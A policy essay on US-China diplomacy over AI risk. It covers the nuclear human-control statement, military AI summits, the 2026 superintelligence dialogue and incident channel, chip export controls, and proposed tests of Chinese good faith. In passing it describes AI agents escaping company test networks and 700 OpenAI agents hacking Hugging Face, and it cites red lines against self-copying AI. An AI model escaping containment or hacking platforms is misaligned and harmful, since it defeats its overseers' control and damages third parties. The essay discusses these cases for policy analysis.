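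Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that the Chinese distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that accepting the statement would separate China from Russia, a partner that had opposed similar language in international bodies. Russia may be less of an obstacle now, since Trump, Xi and Putin announced agreements on nuclear risks after meeting in China in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

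The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records in one sentence that the two presidents agreed to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The next sentence adds that they should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese government's summary repeated the nuclear point, according to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024). The American text does not define human control or give a way to check it.

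Checking compliance would be extremely difficult. The relevant software runs inside each country's most secret command network, where satellites can't observe it as they can missile silos. An inspector who could examine that network might also learn how to disable it, so neither military is likely to let one in. Even a complete inspection would be out of date after the next software update.

The meaning of "control" is also unclear. Suppose an AI warning system predicted that missiles would land in ten minutes and recommended launching at once, and a president did so. The promise would have been kept because a human made the decision, even though the AI's output largely determined it.

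Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The United States and China therefore gave up something neither seems to have wanted. China will probably keep its promise for that reason, but doing so would be poor evidence that it would keep a promise to give up something it did want.

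### Whether the nuclear statement was a start

McGuire calls the nuclear statement sensible but thinks nuclear use is "likely a class of one" among military uses of AI. He says the statement is not a model for agreements that would constrain China's AI development. An AI that tracks submarines helps to win a war, whereas an AI that can launch nuclear weapons on its own mostly adds a risk of starting one by accident.

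Sullivan takes the opposite view. "You need to start somewhere," he told the reporters in Lima, and in 2026 he urged both governments to build on the statement through regular talks between senior officials. He helped negotiate the statement, so he has some reason to think it important. But the slow negotiations support his view in one respect, because Beijing is unlikely to have hesitated for a year over a sentence it planned to ignore.

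If McGuire is right, no second military use should follow, and if Sullivan is right, others should follow in time. The understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 may support Sullivan's view, depending on what it covers. Treasury Secretary Bessent said it covers decisions made by "SI", the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). If SI means superintelligence, the understanding restricts a weapon that neither country has. If the term includes present-day models, the understanding might apply to the drone groups that the PLA wanted DeepSeek to command.

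Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Procurement documents could eventually help to test McGuire's prediction. It would look wrong if new Chinese and American requests for drone software began to require a person's approval for each major strike, and more plausible than it does now if the requests stayed the same.

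### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments have also discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, whose documents are not legally binding. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that the United States endorsed the final document at Seoul in 2024 but China did not, and that neither country endorsed the one at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* page (2026) lists 45 endorsing states, of the 85 that attended.

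| Document | United States | China | States endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, 2023 | Yes | Yes | More than 50 |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Yes | No | 55 |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Yes | No | More than 60 |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | No | No | 45 |

The United States also resists limits on its own military use of AI. In 2025, the nuclear-armed states, including the United States, all voted against or abstained on a United Nations resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

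China's refusals are not a reliable guide to what it would accept from Washington directly. At a summit in Seoul, China rejected similar language on nuclear launches, as a reporter in Lima pointed out to Sullivan, but two months later Xi accepted the principle in a meeting with Biden. Beijing may prefer a bargain between two great powers to a document drafted by American allies.

Public positions are no more reliable. *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, reports that when Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs. Xi's words are hard to weigh because his army is asking companies for "intelligent attack" software, although a person could still control that software.

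### Whether continued military use defeats a safety agreement

China could go on using AI in its army, police and censorship without breaking an agreement to exchange warnings, keep models from helping terrorists make pathogens, or prevent a loss of control over AI. The September 2026 agreement on the incident channel also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That agreement would not forbid Chinese police from using face recognition.

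These uses would also continue without an agreement. The PLA published most of the 9,000 requests before the two governments had agreed on any limit to the use of AI. Continued use is therefore a reason to reject an agreement only if signing would make it worse or deprive the United States of a means of restraining it. In 1963 Washington signed two narrow agreements with a hostile Soviet Union, the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union kept its army in Eastern Europe and its dissidents in prison, but the agreements were still useful because a nuclear war started by mistake would have killed Americans too.

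Even very strict limits on AI development would leave room for military use. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, one of the strictest proposals, would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

The skeptics' best argument is that AI safety itself has military value. Officers hesitate to give a drone swarm to software that sometimes fails to follow orders or attacks the wrong ship. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably would remove that obstacle, and the PLA could benefit quickly because it buys its models from civilian companies. The same research would help censors. Developers can train a model to refuse questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square with much the same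 methods they use for questions about nerve gas. On this view, a safety agreement could strengthen the army and the police even if it mentioned neither.

This is a serious argument, but it applies to some agreements much more than others. A warning that an AI agent had escaped from a company's test network would be of little use to a Chinese missile crew. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop terrorists from making a virus, would not improve face recognition. The argument is strongest against joint research on making models obedient, which an agreement can leave out. Chinese companies also have their own reasons to make models reliable, since businesses won't pay for software that ignores instructions. An agreement does harm only through what China learns from it, or from the talks, and would not have learned anyway.

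Americans could also be safer if some Chinese military systems were more reliable. The PLA wants to use AI to analyze news and other public data and help its leaders interpret world events. If Washington sent an aircraft carrier toward Taiwan as a warning, an unreliable system might wrongly report it as the start of an attack. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend talks on the responsible use of decision aids, though they doubt that the two sides would make binding commitments. The talks would have to help prevent false alarms without helping China with targeting, because a Chinese system that tracked American submarines more reliably would be bad for the United States.

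Because the PLA relies on civilian companies, limiting AI development would also have some military value to Washington. McFaul and Bresnick write that, as far as they know, commercial laboratories rather than the government build China's most capable models. They conclude that chip controls which slow those laboratories will slow the army as well. A verified cap on frontier training in both countries would similarly limit the models the PLA could buy in the future. It would also limit the Pentagon's models. The PLA might try to train its own models in secret, so the cap would have to cover military data centers, which would be the hardest for inspectors to enter.

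McFaul and Bresnick's evidence supports chip controls more than it supports rejecting a safety agreement. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. Washington could keep its controls and still sign an agreement on incident warnings. If Beijing made looser controls a condition of signing and the United States accepted, it would give up a real means of slowing the Chinese military, and the skeptics would be right to object.

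The reply is less convincing when applied to repression. The United States gains something when Chinese warning systems improve, because a false alarm in Beijing could kill Americans, but more accurate censorship does not help Chinese dissidents. Concern for dissidents is a good reason to keep joint work on making models obedient out of an agreement. Refusing to exchange warnings about escaped AI agents seems less likely to help them.

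Some opponents would still refuse, because they think a democracy should not sign agreements on AI with a government that uses it to control its own people. This is a moral objection, not a prediction about China, so no one can settle it with procurement records. These opponents would have to decide whether it also applies to an agreement that might prevent a pandemic, which would kill Chinese dissidents too.

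## What official and unofficial talks have shown

If China joins safety talks to obtain American technology, its delegates would be likely to press for looser export controls or ask how American companies build and test their models, while offering little in return. Chinese delegates did object to the controls at the first official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. But in 2026 Beijing agreed to regular talks and an incident channel even though Washington kept the controls off the agenda. Xi was still calling for cooperation on AI safety three days after Washington tightened the controls. This evidence is thin because outsiders have only short official summaries and what participants told reporters.

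### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 that their officials would discuss AI, and the officials met on May 14, 2024. Two technology specialists led the American team: Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

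The Americans described how they managed AI risks and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI and objected to American restrictions on their industry. Both governments called the meeting constructive but announced no agreement or second session.

McGuire sees the complaint about chip controls as a sign that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology, but it is weak evidence for that. A Chinese government that sincerely wanted to reduce AI risks would probably have complained too, since the controls were its main grievance about AI. American officials had also told reporters beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation, so the Chinese delegates can hardly have expected to win anything that day.

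Another explanation, though only a partial one, is that the delegations did not match. Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States, and a diplomat in that post routinely repeats his government's grievances. He was poorly placed to compare model-testing methods with Chhabra and Center. But he had brought officials from the ministries that regulate AI, who could have discussed testing if Beijing had wanted them to.

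Someone who took notes at the meeting could help settle the question. McGuire's interpretation would look much stronger if the Chinese participants spent most of the meeting on export controls, but weak if they spent ten minutes on them and the rest on risks.

The meeting may also have been more useful than it seemed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the meeting with producing the statement on nuclear weapons six months later. Sullivan gives more of the credit to a longer negotiation in which he took part. Either way, China got no technology from the statement.

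### From Beijing to Manhattan

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. The ministry gave no aim in its announcement. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18 weeks.

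Meanwhile, the dispute over technology got worse. Lim and Kok report that on September 8, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless", but Chinese officials still came to Manhattan twelve days later to talk about AI.

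Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in rooms lent by the bank JPMorgan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen those controls, so excluding them removed the most obvious gain for a delegation seeking technology.

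Washington wanted information. Before the meeting, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share what they knew about threats. Bessent told reporters afterward that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency". This gives some support to the former officials who think talks help Washington learn about China. But American laboratories would be sharing threat reports too, and a report on how criminals had misused an American model could also show Chinese hackers its weaknesses.

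Li described the talks as "not bad", and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid and constructive. The Chinese account did not address the proposal for an alert system.

In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry placed the AI talks under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". This gives skeptics reason to worry, because the team that discusses AI also negotiates tariffs and investment. Beijing could slow the AI talks whenever it wanted a concession on trade, without mentioning chips in an AI meeting. Washington made the same linkage possible by putting its Treasury secretary in charge. If both governments gave the talks to officials who worked only on AI, outsiders could more easily see when either side was trading safety for something else.

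### The September texts

On September 24, the day before the Washington summit ended, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that Trump's officials had just held an AI dialogue with China while he was publicly rejecting guardrails. The summit then produced the SI Dialogue and the incident channel.

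Each government published its own text. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese version. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
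| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. If the term means AI far beyond human ability, an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could argue that no current model qualifies.

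The missing definition is a bigger problem. In July 2026, 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Chinese companies publish models there, so Beijing had an interest in hearing about the attack quickly. Neither text makes clear whether Washington would have to report a similar attack, or whether Beijing would have to report one by Chinese agents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what a notification would contain.

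Washington set its own limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If a Chinese official had said the same, some Americans would probably have taken it as proof that Beijing was not serious. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

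### Shenzhen, and the exchange due in November

On November 10, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

Six days later, Washington announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced American chips. The presidents met anyway, on November 19, for about an hour. Trump told NBC afterward that both favored at least minimum guardrails for SI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology. Bessent reported the broader understanding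 that humans should stay in charge of military decisions.

The Chinese account is much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's opinion, not as an agreement, and did not mention guardrails, military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel.

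It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. On November 17, EconoTimes described it as still to come, and neither Xinhua nor BigGo Finance mentioned a separate session in Shenzhen. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. Neither outlet's account of the summit includes a definition of an incident, a contact point for the channel or a shared method of testing, so if officials did meet, the public has little to judge their work by.

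In May, September and November, American officials described something more definite than the Chinese government did, which could later lead to a false accusation of cheating. If China never shares its testing methods, Americans may say that it broke a promise, although only Bessent is known to have described such an exchange in advance. A short statement published by both governments in both languages would reduce that danger.

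Xi's willingness to keep talking after November 16 counts against the strongest version of the fear, that China takes part only to get chips. But a sentence about AI safety required very little of him, and he had other reasons to want a friendly summit. China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies, and its trade truce with Washington was due to expire on January 10, 2027. Xi even met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

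### Safety knowledge that also helps a rival

If the two sides exchange testing methods, Washington will have to decide how much to share. It faced a similar decision over permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at RAND studied how an accident or a disobedient crew might set off an American weapon, and recommended safeguards. The United States began fitting the locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s.

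In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, gave a public speech about the locks meant to prevent unauthorized use of American nuclear weapons, explaining the idea but not the design. Part of his aim was for Moscow to hear about them, since the United States would be safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not launch a weapon either.

A lock can also make a nuclear force more dangerous. A government that doesn't fully trust its officers may store its warheads away from the missiles. With reliable locks, it can give more warheads to units in the field, ready to launch on its orders. Suppose a country has 20 weapons in the field, each with a 0.1% chance per year of unauthorized use. Locks cut that chance by 90%, and the country then puts 200 weapons in the field.

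before the locks: 20 × 0.1% = 2%

after the locks: 200 × 0.01% = 2%

The chance of unauthorized use is about the same as before, but the country now has ten times as many weapons ready for an authorized attack. If it had kept only 20 in the field, the locks would have made everyone safer. The same could happen with AI if a fix made the software in Chinese drones fail a tenth as often and the army then used it in ten times as many drones.

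The United States was more cautious with Pakistan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it paid for training and equipment to protect Pakistan's arsenal but decided not to hand over the locks, partly because their design could reveal secrets about American weapons. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Chinese engineers would have a similar reason to distrust safety software from an American laboratory.

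Jeffrey Ding studied American help with nuclear safety in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that a rival can use a simple safety technology once it knows the general idea, but that a complicated one requires the two countries' experts to work closely, because much of the knowledge involved is not written down. If AI safety is similar, the most useful help would also be the riskiest to give, since experts who spend months together will talk about more than safety.

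Americans can avoid much of the risk in AI talks by choosing what to share. They can report that an agent escaped from a test network, when it happened and which systems it reached, without describing an unrepaired flaw that let it out. They can explain who decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and share test results for a model that anyone can download. It would be much riskier to hand over the questions used to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, or unpublished methods of making AI agents reliable over long tasks. Those methods would be valuable to an army and to any Chinese company selling agents.

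Before sharing anything, officials should check what Chinese developers can already read in published papers, because withholding a method that has been public for a year protects nothing.

Some Chinese proposals raise the same problem. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange methods of evaluating models and of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A government might ask for this because it wants technology or because it is worried about its own models. Bessent also expects to exchange testing methods. Cai's warning against using security to justify restrictions on cloud services, open-source models and scientific exchange is closer to a request for technology.

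### Whether chip controls belong in the talks

McGuire and Amodei would tighten the controls while talks go on, and some critics of the controls would loosen them. In September, Greer favored leaving the controls out of the talks.

The best argument for loosening chip controls is that China has little reason to accept limits from a country that is trying to keep it behind. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees the American "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. A commercial argument is that the controls push Chinese buyers toward Chinese chips, which helps American companies' rivals.

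If Washington traded chips for a promise, China could break the promise the day after the chips arrived and keep using them for years. Washington made a similar mistake with missiles when it waived sanctions in exchange for a Chinese promise. Loosening chip controls just to keep China talking would also teach Beijing that it could get chips by threatening to leave the talks.

Leaving export controls out of talks on incident warnings is sensible. Both countries benefit from hearing about an escaped AI agent, so neither should have to make concessions to get a warning. Export controls would be much harder to leave out of negotiations over a limit on AI development, because such a limit is largely about chips. Beijing would expect something in return for accepting less computing power than it wanted, and a better hotline would probably not be enough.

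If Washington ever traded chips for a limit, it could deliver them in installments, which would reduce the loss from a broken promise but not eliminate it. For example, it could approve 100,000 advanced chips in ten equal shipments, each sent only after inspectors had confirmed that China was keeping to the limit. If China cheated after the third shipment, it would have gained 30,000 chips, about a tenth of the number needed for a 100-day training run of 10²⁷ operations, and it could add them to the chips it already had.

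The new controls of November 2026 will give some evidence of whether safety talks can survive without concessions on chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to strain relations. If Beijing canceled the next exchange because of them, McGuire could say that Beijing had only ever wanted chips, and a critic of the controls could say that Washington had driven away a willing partner. To tell which was right, Americans would need to know whether Beijing had contributed usefully to the talks before it left.

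### Unofficial dialogues

In a Track II dialogue, experts or former officials from rival states meet without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI and national security since 2019. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing published a list of red lines that AI systems should not cross, such as copying themselves without human approval.

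Participants in these dialogues can say things about American fears that officials can't, but such meetings usually have rules against quoting other participants, and their joint statements list what everyone could accept. The red lines show that the scientists agreed about self-copying AI, but not whether any American arrived thinking that China would cheat, or whether a Chinese colleague's answer changed that person's mind. The verification paper that American and Chinese researchers published in November 2026 has the same limitation.

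There is very little published evidence that unofficial (Track II) dialogue has changed American participants' views of China on AI. Participants' praise for the meetings is weak evidence, because people who expect nothing from such meetings seldom go. Participants may also come to think better of the Chinese scientists they met without changing their opinion of the Chinese government.

Chinese scholars have published their own concerns. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua center, fears that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. She considers a broad cooperation framework unrealistic and suggests joint or parallel exercises and agreed terms for risks. Cai says China would refuse to be "folded passively" into rules that the United States wrote alone. American skeptics could respond to both points without trusting Beijing, for example by offering to draft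 the definition of an incident with China.

The Cold War provides a better-documented case of persuasion. During the 1960s, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings that missile defenses would speed up the arms race by making each side build more missiles. Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected this argument when American officials made it to him in 1967, because he thought defending people was obviously good. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. The scientists probably helped bring about this change, though Soviet leaders also had reason to fear that American defenses would be better than their own.

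Organizers of AI dialogues could collect better evidence with little effort. Before a meeting, they could ask each American how likely China is to report a serious AI incident within two days, and what would change that estimate. They could ask again a month and a year later, and publish the answers without names. They should also ask people who were invited but couldn't come. If both groups changed their estimates by the same amount, the cause was probably the news rather than the meeting.

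Technology can also leak through Track II meetings. Engineers from AI companies know far more trade secrets than diplomats do, so the companies should decide beforehand what their employees may discuss.

### Four tests that the talks could run

The official talks could provide better evidence if Washington decided in advance what it would count as a good or bad result.

| What to observe | Result that would weaken the fear | Result that would support it |
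|---|---|---|
| Who comes and what they ask | Chinese safety testers bring findings of their own and ask about dangers | Diplomats talk only about chips, or engineers mostly ask how American models are built |
| Whether talks continue without chip controls on the agenda | Sessions happen on time and produce agreed work | China cancels them, or demands looser controls before it will continue |
| Incident warnings | China sends prompt, accurate warnings, including some about incidents Washington had not heard of | Washington repeatedly learns of serious incidents elsewhere, or the warnings are false |
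| Both sides test the same open-weight model | They reach the same findings, even when these embarrass a Chinese company | Chinese testers understate the dangers, or keep pressing for secret test material |

Washington needs to decide first what would count as bad faith, because a determined skeptic could interpret almost anything that way, calling it stalling if China sends diplomats and spying if it sends engineers. The engineers' questions are more informative than their job titles. Washington could record every request and have people outside the negotiating team separate those about dangers from those about building better models. In a meeting about escaped agents, for instance, asking how quickly the company noticed the escape is about safety, while asking how it trained the agents to work for days without help is probably about capability.

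The second test has already begun. Chinese officials came to Manhattan for talks that excluded chip controls, and Xi continued to support talks after the November 16 curbs. Neither event involved much work. A stronger result would be a year of regular sessions that produced a definition of an incident, a list of people on call and a joint exercise, all without concessions on chips.

The third test has to wait for an incident. Past lines of communication give some reason for doubt. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China was angry with the United States in both cases. Calling to warn about a Chinese company's mistake would be different, and perhaps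 more embarrassing.

To judge whether China reports honestly, Washington could compare China's warnings with incidents it learned about from companies, security researchers or spies. Even if Washington independently learned of three serious Chinese incidents in a year and China had reported all three, the true rate of reporting could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. A dishonest government would also report incidents it expected Americans to discover anyway, so the best evidence would be a true warning about something Washington could not have learned another way. The two governments could use drills to test how fast the channel works, but a drill cannot show whether China would admit a real failure.

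Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would suit the fourth test. Its weights are public, and Moonshot has said publicly that removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test. Testers in each country could run the same published test on identical copies, submit sealed results and open them together. They could also retrain the model a little to see how easily the missing skill came back. If the Chinese testers reported that it came back within hours, they would be publishing bad news about a leading Chinese company.

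The testers should agree beforehand on how close their results must be to count as a match. On 400 tasks of which the model solves about half, two honest teams could differ by up to seven percentage points by chance. They would also need to use the same software and time limits, since a model with more time or better tools usually scores higher. If the results didn't match, the testers would have reason to rerun the test before accusing anyone of lying.

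### How a rival could pass and cheat later

A government that planned to exploit a future agreement would want to pass most of these tests. It would give up little by passing and might persuade Washington to sign something more valuable. It could send polite engineers, report a few minor incidents and test a public model honestly, then hide a training run once a limit took effect.

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is acting in good faith. Suppose also that an honest government would pass each of four easy tests 90% of the time, and an exploiter 80% of the time. If China passes all four, the official's estimate should rise only to about 62%. It should rise less if the results are linked, as they would be if one person in Beijing had ordered everybody to cooperate.

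One harder test can be stronger evidence than all four together, because a government planning to exploit an agreement would be much less likely to pass it. Letting foreign monitors into a large working data center might be such a test, if they could move around freely and China could not do its secret training elsewhere.

A government can also pass an early test in good faith and later change its mind. China's hacking fell while it feared sanctions and rose again afterward, and an AI agreement would face the same danger if the reward for cheating grew or new leaders took over. Good conduct on the incident channel in 2027 would therefore justify relying on the channel in 2028, and perhaps trying some joint testing, but not accepting a training limit without inspections.

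Easy tests are still worth running because China might fail them. A country seeking to exploit an agreement may be too impatient to wait for a bigger gain, or too secretive to report even a small accident. If an AI agent escaped and Beijing sent no warning, even though it had almost nothing to lose by sending one, Washington would have good reason to doubt that Beijing would admit to a forbidden training run.
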